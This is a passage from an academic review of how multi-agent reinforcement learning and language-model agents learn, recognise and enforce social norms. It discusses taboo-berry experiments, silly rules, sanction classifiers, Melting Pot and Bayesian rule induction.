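Hadfield and Weingast reply more boldly. They add nothing to utility and derive a stable normative order from self-interested agents who coordinate their punishments. If their model is sound, a group could keep its norms even if every member followed them only to avoid punishment, although the norms would be vulnerable wherever punishment was weak.

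The bad man may be dangerous, but he isn't ignorant of the law, since he has every reason to find out exactly what it punishes. Similarly, an agent that lacks an internal point of view may still recognise norms, though there is good reason to expect it to break them.

### A theory that does without reward

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the starting point that the preceding replies share. They model a person as an actor whose brain contains something like a language model, which predicts how a sequence is likely to continue. To decide what to do, the person in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The person then acts on the predicted answer, and no part of the process maximises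 a reward.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Behaviour is normative if a convention of approving and disapproving, shared by a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. The paper makes these ideas precise by imagining edits to a person's memory. If replacing someone's memories of people queueing with memories of people crowding the counter makes them more likely to crowd, they are sensitive to convention. If adding memories of a stranger telling off a queue-jumper makes them less likely to push in, they are sensitive to sanctions.

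A sanction can work by informing people other than its target. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear it or suffer from it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave. Leibo and colleagues think this kind of learning is difficult for standard reinforcement learning, where a sanction affects an agent by changing that agent's own reward.

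They also treat rational choice as a norm. Economists and managers expect one another to list the options, predict their consequences and pick the best, and they punish those who don't. Journals reject the economist's paper, and a manager without a defensible cost-benefit analysis gets into trouble. In other settings people expect something else. The 2026 paper cites a study of expert Hadza bow makers, who systematically lacked knowledge of some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way", and their bows work well enough to supply most of the meat in their diet.

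Skilled people can apparently follow an inherited practice, such as bow-making, very well while knowing only some of the reasons for it. This counts against making knowledge of purpose a condition of competence, as *Full-Stack Alignment* does. The comparison with norms is imperfect, because people can tell that a bow is bad when it misses its target, but they may never see a similar sign that a norm is pointless.

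The main argument for the theory is simplicity. Leibo and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that reward-based theories can account for the same facts. But those theories need a mechanism for maximising and a utility function that the modeller supplies from outside, while theirs needs only prediction. Prediction can also imitate maximising. If a powerful enough network is told that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, it will produce the move that does so. Their theory also allows behaviour to shape preferences. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Reward-based theories can accommodate this only by adding parts, such as a slow evolutionary process that creates the preferences.

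This may not make the theory simpler. A utility function can fit on one line, whereas the predictive network starts with a whole culture already in its weights. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the approach explains less about how culture began or how people acquire it as they develop. If both theories can account for every choice people make, observing more choices won't show which is right.

Actors in the theory start out culturally competent, so it can't be used to defend agents trained from scratch on reward. It also doesn't fully support thick models, because it requires a norm to have a shared pattern of sanctions but not a justification. The claim that a newcomer will adopt a group's existing norms is a conjecture in the 2026 paper, not a result.

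### Two identical queues

Customers in two imaginary towns line up outside the bakery in exactly the same way. In one town they are following a norm, while in the other each customer likes standing in line and would do so whatever anyone else did. Someone who watched the lines for a hundred mornings could not tell which town had the norm.

The difference appears when somebody pushes in. The customers behind lose time, so they may grumble in either town. But if the customers ahead, who lose nothing, also object, they are probably enforcing a norm. The table shows what to expect from a Southgate customer and two kinds of Northgate customer.

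| What happens | Likes queueing (Southgate) | Fears disapproval (Northgate) | Accepts the norm (Northgate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other customers start crowding the counter | Still stands in line | Joins the crowd | Probably joins the crowd |
| There is a chance to push in unseen | Stands in line | Pushes in | Stands in line |
| Someone pushes in further back | Doesn't mind | Objects only if staying silent has a price | Objects |

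No single row is enough to tell these motives apart. An unseen chance to break the rule separates people who comply out of fear from those who accept the norm, but it cannot separate those who accept the norm from those who simply like queueing. This test is close to the measure Gonzalez-Cabrera suggests for intrinsic motivation, which is how much a person's compliance depends on outside rewards. The crowded counter separates most norm followers from people who like queueing, but someone who queued on moral principle might also stay in line alone. In that case, only the reaction to a harmless intrusion would show that the person was following a norm.

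Suppose an observer thinks a town is equally likely to have a norm or only a taste, and that customers ahead of an intruder object 60% of the time if there is a norm and 5% of the time if there is only a taste. After a hundred orderly mornings, the odds are still even. One objection from a customer ahead of an intruder shifts them to 12 to 1 in favour of a norm.

If Leibo and colleagues are right, Southgate's taste for lines also developed over time. People there may like lines because they have stood in them for years, and the taste might slowly fade if enough of their neighbours began crowding the counter. The pattern of disapproval would then be the most dependable difference between the towns.

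An agent that learns from reward could discover this difference by pushing in, provided that disapproval lowers its reward. In Northgate, people both ahead of it and behind it would complain, while in Southgate only those behind would. An agent trained to imitate recordings of orderly mornings could not discover the difference.

### Where the fault lies

Most of these objections do not rule out game theory, because its utility functions can include expectations, disapproval and duties if the modeller adds them. But utility functions poorly represent an agent's acceptance of a rule as a reason to act. This limitation affects whether an agent will follow a norm more than whether it can detect one.

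Training an agent on individual reward is a more serious problem for compliance, since the agent pushes in whenever that increases its reward. But it doesn't explain why an agent would fail to recognise a norm, because the agent still gains by learning what Northgate punishes.

A failure to recognise a norm is more likely to come from limits on what the agent can represent. To learn "first come, first served", an agent has to represent who came first. If it sees only where each customer is standing now, no reward could teach it the rule, because the line looks the same whether or not someone has just pushed in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes more generally that rewards which depend only on the present state cannot express preferences about how events unfold over time, and it mentions richer formal languages that can. Memory would solve this problem, as it would for delayed punishment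 in the first section, so the limit applies to particular designs and not to multi-agent reinforcement learning as such.

An experimenter could test this diagnosis by training four kinds of agent in Northgate, with and without a memory of arrivals, and with and without a reward for conforming. If the diagnosis is right, only agents with the memory will be able to tell a queue-jumper from someone who waited. Among those agents, only the ones rewarded for conforming will still wait their turn when nobody is watching.

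## Which norms do agents learn when they are trained together?

Experiments on agents that learn together from scratch provide evidence about the prediction that reward alone won't teach an agent to recognise a norm. In one of the most detailed, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a simulated world in which some foods were taboo. Their agents began by acting at random, with no concept of a rule or a punishment.

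### A berry whose poison acts late

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, moved around a small grid for 1,000 steps and ate berries, which regrew quickly. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the coloured pixels near it. Berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous. The poison had no effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the poisoned agent ate was worth 1 point instead of 4. None of the agents could see which agents were poisoned.

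Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour. Firing cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world:

- With no taboo, a hit always lost points for both agents.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, although it couldn't see its own mark. Hitting a marked agent gained the shooter 15 points overall and removed the mark.
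- With two taboos, eating a harmless teal berry had the same social consequences as eating a pink one.

The teal taboo is a silly rule. The mark acts as a classification institution because it shows all the agents which of them have committed a punishable act, but the agents do any punishing themselves. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" announced which acts were unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced the law.

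The pink taboo is useful because the poison acts after a delay. Suppose an agent eats a berry every five steps. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the points it later loses to the poison are worth about 22 when it eats the pink berry, which brings only 4. It would do better to avoid pink, but it eats about twenty more berries before the poison acts, so it can't easily tell which one poisoned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The training procedure made it harder by cutting experience into stretches of 100 steps, so that a pink berry and its first ill effect never fell in the same stretch.

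An agent can lose 35 points to a neighbour's beam within a few steps of eating a berry, and it can learn from that without knowing about the poison. By the arithmetic in the first section, a berry worth 4 points isn't worth eating once the chance of losing 35 exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Köster and colleagues mention a parallel in the many human cultures that depend on maize and soak it in an alkaline solution. Soaking prevents long-term harm to health, although the people who do it often don't know why it helps.

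### Enforcement first, compliance second

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the pink berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over roughly a billion steps of training. With one or two taboos, it fell quickly. After the initial learning, groups with taboos also collected more total reward than groups without, even though each correct punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20 points.

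The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked neighbours, which only lost them points. They then became better at hitting marked ones, and successful punishments rose steeply. After that, they began to eat fewer taboo berries, and punishments declined along with the offences. Compliance was unlikely to come first, because an agent has little reason to give up a teal berry until its neighbours punish reliably.

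Groups with two taboos unexpectedly earned more than groups with one for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. The difference was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. Late in training, the groups with two taboos also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though they had twice as many forbidden colours.

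The proposed explanation is that a second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Practice on one taboo helps them enforce the other, because chasing and hitting a marked neighbour takes the same skill whatever the neighbour has eaten. Agents still have to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately, but reliable punishment makes the pink taboo easier to learn.

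The evidence for this explanation is reasonably good but uneven. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually. They put a copy of an agent in an empty room with a single object, switched off learning and timed how long it took to approach the object, up to a limit of 30 steps. Agents from groups with taboos tended to avoid pink berries, and those from groups with two taboos also avoided teal ones. Agents trained with two taboos were more ready to shoot a marked neighbour, as the explanation predicts.

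*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that some populations with one taboo relapsed into shooting innocent neighbours, while populations with two taboos did not. The second taboo, the silly rule, also tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify because there were more berry colours or a longer delay. But the pattern was irregular, and of the group sizes tested, from six to ten agents, groups of eight benefited most. Adding a pointless rule is therefore not a dependable way to improve training.

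In a post on DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues argue that the result depends on modelling how agents learn. In a typical game-theoretic model, "punish" is a single choice that a player can make perfectly from the start. An agent on the grid has to find the offender, turn towards it and fire, so punishing is a skill it can improve.

### Silly rules as evidence about the group

Silly rules served a different purpose in an earlier model. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) simulated groups whose members already know every rule and need no practice at punishing, but don't know how many other members will punish a breach.

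Each interaction involves a victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from compliance and loses 1 from a breach. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still finds out whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they are punishers. Any member can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

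If a fraction θ of members are punishers, the victim's average result under an important rule is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. Leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. Each member estimates θ by counting the punishers and non-punishers it has met and adding these to starting counts that reflect its earlier beliefs. A confident member might start with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, an estimate of 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this to 30/51, or 0.59. A member whose confidence has collapsed might start with 1.2 and 0.8, also an estimate of 0.6, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, so staying no longer seems worthwhile.

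Silly rules help this nervous member because they supply more observations at little risk. The model adds interactions about silly rules without reducing the number of important ones. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, the member observes about ten bystanders for each interaction that involves an important rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the simulation on 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When 60% of members were punishers but everyone had become unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules still existed after 250 rounds, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the better outcome because membership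 had become harmful.

Both benefits required signalling to take little from members' payoffs. If members were already confident about one another, silly rules only lowered those payoffs, and when each signal lowered them by 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed.

No agent in this model learns a norm, because the designers give the agents all the rules. The model still suggests that an AI system that treated silly rules as noise might overlook behaviour that a community expects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who smoke the feathers of their arrows and keep the finished arrows warm. Ethnographers could find no practical function for much of this. A machine that copied only what makes an arrow fly would leave these steps out, even though the Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

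The model also gives reason to worry about AI systems that don't enforce any rules. If self-driving cars ignored the silly rules of the road, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about rules in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how much this would matter.

### Learning whom to punish

The agents in the berry world punished because the designers rewarded them for punishing the right targets. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Vinitsky and colleagues, removes the list of taboos, so the agents have to decide among themselves what to punish. The paper first appeared in 2021 and came out in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2023.

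1. A public record lists every occasion when one agent had another within range of its beam. It includes what the scene looked like and whether the agent fired. Holding fire counts as approval.
2. The agent trains a private classifier on this record. Given a scene, the classifier outputs a number Ψ between 0 and 1, which rises with how typical the scene is of those the group punishes.
3. If the agent fires when Ψ is at least 0.5, it receives a bonus. If it fires when Ψ is lower, it pays a penalty, which in the main experiments was twice the bonus. Holding fire brings neither.
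4. The agent learns a policy that maximises its reward from the game plus these bonuses and penalties. The classifier's verdict is one of the policy's inputs.
5. After 50 million steps the classifier stops learning, while the policy continues.

In this game, agents learn to comply from being hit by other agents' beams, as there is no direct reward for compliance. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

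The classifier can turn a slight tendency into a rule. Training minimises the average of −log Ψ over punished scenes plus the average of −log(1 − Ψ) over unpunished ones, so the two groups have equal weight however rare punishment is. Suppose half of all scenes show a free rider, and agents are still acting almost at random, shooting free riders 6% of the time and others 4% of the time. Free riders then appear in 60% of the punished scenes and about 49.5% of the unpunished ones. A well-trained classifier gives free riders a Ψ of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.495), or about 0.55, and everyone else a Ψ of about 0.44. Shooting free riders now earns a bonus and shooting anyone else incurs a penalty, so the gap between the two rates will widen.

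Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In one, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of the berries increases, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red as from other colours, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is probably a free rider. In the other game, agents collect apples that grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

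Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games than agents without it. In the berry game, the most common colour made up more than half of all berries on average. The number of shots stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents shot. Agents with the classifier were also more likely to shoot an agent for departing from the group's established pattern.

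Some groups settled on planting blue, although every agent would have preferred red or green. If agents happen to plant blue early on and shoot the free riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and it becomes the norm. This is an example, among learning agents, of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else". Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the method might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

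They also removed or altered parts of the agent. When the classifier kept learning throughout, earnings in the cleaning game rose quickly and then fell. This may be because, once agents stop committing an offence, no new examples of its being punished enter the record, so the classifier stops classing the offence as punishable and agents start committing it again. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had seen, the group did better than one without classifiers but worse than one with the public record.

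The classifier is given a single image, so it can learn only norms whose breach shows in that image. It would miss breaches of "first come, first served" because, like the bakery agent without a memory, it can't tell who arrived first. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving it short video clips.

### Norms that favour the worst-off

A group that settles on blue berries has a norm that nobody would have chosen. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) want to prevent a worse outcome, in which a norm benefits some agents at the expense of others. They object that agents which learn norms from existing behaviour take what the group does as a guide to what it ought to do. Their RAWL·E agents follow the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours whatever most improves the position of the worst-off.

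Four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being depends on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, a RAWL·E agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 if the lowest well-being in the group has risen, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised that lowest well-being but did not.

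With these numbers, a RAWL·E agent gets a larger immediate reward for throwing a berry to the worst-off agent than for eating it. An ordinary agent in the comparison group receives 1.0 for eating a berry and only 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent receives 0.8 for eating, minus 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent, for a total of 0.4. If it throws that agent a berry instead, it receives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

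The results are consistent with this incentive. The worst-off agent's average well-being was 10.8 in the allotment version and 7.2 in the comparison group. The Gini index of well-being, which is 0 under perfect equality, was 0.10 instead of 0.20, and total well-being was 59.8 instead of 51.5. The worst-off agent ate 4.5 berries instead of 3.8, but this difference was not statistically significant. Groups survived only slightly longer, for about 48 steps instead of 47.

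Woodgate and colleagues record what the agents learn as if-then rules and call a rule a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. With four agents, that means all of them. Under one such rule, an agent with high health and a fair number of berries throws one if a neighbour is badly off. But no agent punishes another for keeping its berries. The only sanction comes from the agent's own reward function, so under Bicchieri's definition the rule looks more like a shared habit, such as brushing one's teeth, than a social norm.

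### Designed norms and discovered norms

Some of what looks like learned normative behaviour in these studies was there from the start.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What the agents had to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Taboo colours, marks on offenders, the beam, a reward for hitting a marked agent | How to move and aim; whom to hit; which colours lead to punishment |
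| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | All the rules and payoffs, and which members punish | How many members punish, and so whether to stay |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The beam, a public record, colours that reveal recent work, a reward for punishing as the group does | Which berry to plant or pollution to clean; whom to punish |
| Woodgate and colleagues | A reward for helping the worst-off, another for throwing berries, knowledge of everyone's well-being | When to throw a berry instead of eating it |

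Only Vinitsky's agents chose their own norm, and they had only three colours of berry or two kinds of pollution to choose from. The designers had already made the relevant behaviour visible by colouring the agents. Such agents could hardly invent a norm about something the designers hadn't thought of.

In both studies, the designers also reward agents for using the beam to punish, so neither study explains why anyone would take on the burden of enforcing norms. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't shown that punishment would evolve. They guess that if agents that failed to punish also received a mark, others would learn to punish them too.

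Because the norm in the berry world is fixed in advance, the experiment leaves out the most interesting part of where norms come from. Fixing the norm is still fair when testing whether agents can recognise norms, because an agent that joins a human group also finds norms already in place. Newer work on language models also uses designed norms to test recognition. *Reading the Room* uses 48 silly norms that are never stated to the model, some of which are ordinary writing instructions, such as a minimum of 400 words.

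### Does avoiding the berry count as following a norm?

The agents with two taboos identified the two forbidden colours out of 24, and they punished offenders who had done them no harm. They learned this from reward; the designers had not built in any representation of a norm. This counts against the unqualified claim in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such agents "cannot recognize existing norms". But the counterexample is narrow, because the norm was in force from the start of training, every breach left a mark, and each agent had up to a million episodes to learn. Agents that join a group later can't break its rules that often, so they need other ways to learn them.

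It is harder to say whether the agents follow the norm. In the empty room they tended to avoid the teal berry although nobody was there to punish them, like the bakery customer who waits her turn when nobody is watching. But in training, an agent that ate a taboo berry received a mark whether or not anyone was near, and stayed marked until another agent shot it. Eating the berry alone was never safe, so the agents had no reason to learn the difference between private and public breaches. If the mark appeared only when another agent was watching, a reward-maximising agent with good enough perception should learn to eat teal berries in private.

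By Gonzalez-Cabrera's standard, the agents in the berry world follow their taboos without endorsing them, because they don't find compliance rewarding in itself. Vinitsky's agents are an odd intermediate case, since they find it rewarding to punish as the group does but don't find compliance rewarding. A person with those motives would punish others for breaking a norm but break it themselves when unobserved.

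Other tests require more than compliance and punishment. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal that normative behaviour includes compliance, enforcement and commentary. It asks whether compliance based on social learning can be enough, in which case female fruit flies would qualify, because they create local traditions by copying one another's choice of mate. If enforcement is also necessary, the flies do not qualify but the berry agents do. If commentary is necessary too, the berry agents do not qualify either, because they cannot express the difference between "I do not like your behavior" and "Your behavior is inappropriate".

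Köster and colleagues reply that punishment can itself be a message. They suggest reading the beam like a raised eyebrow, which may work by making someone feel shame. But in their simulation the message always arrives with the loss of 35 points, so the results can't show whether the message alone would have any effect. *Punish and Voice* separates the two. In its public-good game, both people and simulated agents face punishment alone, a message about the norm, or a combination, and the combination raises cooperation most. The simulated agents weigh their own payoff against how salient the norm is to them. Their designers built in this sensitivity to norms, whereas the berry agents have only reward.

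Simple learning alone doesn't disqualify the agents, because much human enforcement may be simple too. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, so a child may be unfriendly to someone who breaks a norm just because the behaviour is unusual. In this account, children's enforcement builds on their earlier compliance. The berry agents learned in the opposite order because, unlike a child, they didn't join a group that already enforced its norms, and they had to become competent enforcers before there was anything to comply with.

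The agents give no sign of knowing what their taboos are for. If pink berries stopped being poisonous but still marked the agents that ate them, the agents would have an incentive to keep punishing one another for eating them.

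## How can an agent that joins a group work out the norms already in force?

A newcomer can learn a group's norms by practising in a simulation before it arrives and by watching what the members do. It can't learn them by breaking them as often as the berry agents did.

### Practising with the wrong partners

Agents usually practise by self-play, in which several learners train together in a simulation. This works well for Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in such two-player games, so an agent can learn one from copies of itself and then face a human champion. This guarantee fails when players have to coordinate and can do so in more than one way.

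In their traffic game, ten cars move around a grid, gaining 1 for each destination they reach and losing 5 for each collision with another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Cars did well with the partners they had trained with, but a car that moved from a left-driving group to a right-driving one earned less. Both conventions bring the same reward, so the cars could not learn from reward which one strangers would use.

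Another of their games allows far more conventions. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, so two pairs that train separately will almost never learn the same code.

*Full-Stack Alignment* is right that an agent trained only with agents of its own kind may not know a human group's conventions. But this is because the agent lacks a fact about the group, and a better way of representing norms would not supply it.

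### Adding a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is observationally augmented self-play. The newcomer still trains with simulated partners, but it also has some records of the real group. Each record consists of a situation s and the action a that a member took in it. Training then tries to maximise, for each simulated agent i:

expected reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(s, a)

Here πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to the recorded action, the sum runs over the records for that agent, and λ sets how much the records count. The second term is zero if the policy gives the member's action a probability of 1, and it falls below zero as that probability decreases.

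The records only have to move the simulated group far enough towards the real group's convention for reward to lead it the rest of the way. Suppose ten simulated drivers start with six on the left and four on the right, and take turns switching to the side that most of the others use. All ten end up on the left. Now suppose the newcomer has seen two drivers in the real town keep right, so it starts two of the six left-hand drivers on the right instead. Six drivers now start on the right, and all ten end up there.

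A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, for an idealised learning rule, observations of a group never shrink the basin of the group's convention, and some enlarge it. The proof covers two-player games in which an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it.

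In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each car, were enough for a car that trained with them to fit in among nine drivers it had never met. An agent that only imitated the same observations did not learn to drive well. In the language game, a speaker could manage by imitation alone, since it needs only one symbol for each landmark, but a listener could not.

The most surprising result came from the Stag Hunt, a grid game in which two agents can each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag at the same moment and get 5 each. No run of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting, because hunting brings nothing while the partner is still bad at it. Lerer and Peysakhovich used different payoffs to train agents that did hunt together, then recorded what they did. With a moderate number of these records, newcomers often learned this convention, and they earned more than pairs that had trained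 together without the records.

So reinforcement learners can join an existing convention, but the conditions were favourable. The designers had an accurate simulator, the group was already in a stable equilibrium, and no one gained by departing from cooperation. The newcomer did all its learning before it arrived, so it could not correct a mistake afterwards. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave conflicting interests to future work, and social norms in Bicchieri's sense arise from such conflicts.

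Extending the method to social norms would require a simulator that models disapproval. Suppose a group frowns on anyone who takes the bigger slice of cake. If the simulator includes the frowns and makes them unpleasant enough, equal division is an equilibrium, and a few observations could be enough for training to reach it. Without the frowns, taking the bigger slice earns more, so training rewards the agent for behaviour that conflicts with the observations.

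### Meeting strangers in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a broader test of how agents cope with strangers. Each test places agents in a simulated world they know, with a background population they have never met. Agents can train in the world without limit beforehand, but their policies stay fixed during the test, so they can adapt only through memory of what has happened so far in the episode.

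*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the Melting Pot suite to more than 50 worlds and more than 250 tests. In visitor mode, unfamiliar agents outnumber the agents under test, partly to test whether a visitor can observe the majority's conventions and norms and act on them without retraining. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority. Universalisation mode fills the world with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

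High scores in training often did not carry over to play with strangers. In Stag Hunt training, some agents that shared their rewards did about as well as agents that kept their own, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where someone has to clean a river before berries will grow, only the agents that shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random.

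A 2023 contest invited outside teams to do better in four of these worlds, including a berry-planting game like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 tests they had not seen, and that eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winner used rules its programmers had written separately for each world, including ways to tell strangers from teammates and to avoid being hit, rather than learned behaviour.

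Many high-scoring teams did little for the strangers they met. In one recording, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then divided the territory between themselves. The ranking counted only the tested agents' own rewards, so it did not penalise this. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that Melting Pot remained unsolved.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate the entries' social abilities from their general skill. They treated an entry's expected score as the product of seven factors, one for each social demand, such as following a convention. Each factor is the entry's ability to meet that demand if the test makes it, and a baseline for that entry otherwise. If an entry had a baseline of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.6, its expected score would be 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a test with no social demands, and 0.95⁶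 × 0.6, or about 0.44, in a test that demanded only convention following.

The higher-scoring entries had higher baselines, but some lower-scoring entries were significantly better at following conventions than some entries that outscored them. These estimates are indirect because they depend on the organisers' labels for which abilities each test required. For example, the labels for sanctioning and teaching applied to the same tests, so the analysis could not distinguish the two abilities.

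The contest ranking is therefore weak evidence about norm recognition. A visitor may score badly because it missed a norm or because it is bad at gathering berries. It may also score well by noticing a norm and exploiting the agents that follow it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applies the same approach to language-model agents.

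### What a detour reveals

A newcomer can also reason explicitly about which rules would explain what it sees. Suppose it arrives at a park and doesn't know whether people are allowed to cross the lawn. It starts with a probability of 0.05 that a norm forbids crossing. It expects a walker to go round the lawn with probability 0.9 if the norm exists, but only 0.2 if it doesn't, because crossing is quicker.

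By Bayes' rule, each walker who goes round multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

| Walkers who have gone round | Odds of a norm | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.24 to 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 4.80 to 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 21.6 to 1 | 96% |

Seeing someone walk straight across is evidence against a norm. The probability of this is 0.1 if there is a norm and 0.8 if there isn't, so seeing it divides the odds of a norm by 8. If it happened after three detours, the probability of a norm would fall from 83% to 37%.

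This is a way of inferring a constraint from demonstrations. The newcomer looks for differences between what people do and what would suit them best, so it has to know what would suit them. Suppose the grass is soaked and 85% of walkers would go round even without a norm. Three detours should then raise the probability of a norm only from 5% to about 6%. A newcomer that doesn't know the grass is wet, and still assumes that only 20% would go round without a norm, will be 83% sure of a norm that may not exist.

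Watching for longer makes the error worse. After ten detours, the newcomer should still put the probability of a norm below 9%, but the mistaken newcomer is practically certain that there is one. The opposite mistake would make it miss a real norm. If the grass is dry and walkers would much rather cross, a newcomer that thinks they enjoy the longer path will stay at 6% when it should have reached 83%.

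As with the two bakery queues, sanctions would help. If bystanders scold someone for crossing the lawn, wet grass is a poor explanation.

### Rules that an agent can plan with

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents agents that reason this way. Tan Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the work gives some idea of what one critic of purely preference-based methods would build instead.

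Their world combines parts of several Melting Pot games. Agents eat apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Apples grow more slowly as a river gets dirty, but agents can clean it. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

Oldenburg and Tan call this a norm-augmented Markov game. It is an ordinary Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms the whole group follows, apart from occasional lapses. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 if it hasn't. There are two kinds:

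- A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not bring about. For example, an agent must not move into a cell if the cell holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty.

The designers subtract a penalty from an agent's reward each time it breaches a norm, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in that norm. Other agents do not impose this penalty. Because the designers made the agents want to comply, the experiments mainly test whether the agents can find out what the norms are.

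The agents plan using a model of how the world works. Most of the time they plan to collect apples while avoiding prohibited moves. When an obligation is triggered, they plan how to fulfil it, then return to collecting apples. If several obligations are waiting, they fulfil them in the order they arose.

An agent that is unsure of the norms can decide which rules to obey in two ways. Under thresholding, it obeys a rule once the rule's probability reaches 0.95. Under sampling, it draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again.

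The planner also supplies the likelihoods, which were assumed in the lawn example. To assess a candidate rule, the learner works out the value, Q, that each action would have for another agent if that rule were in force. It then assumes that the other agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).

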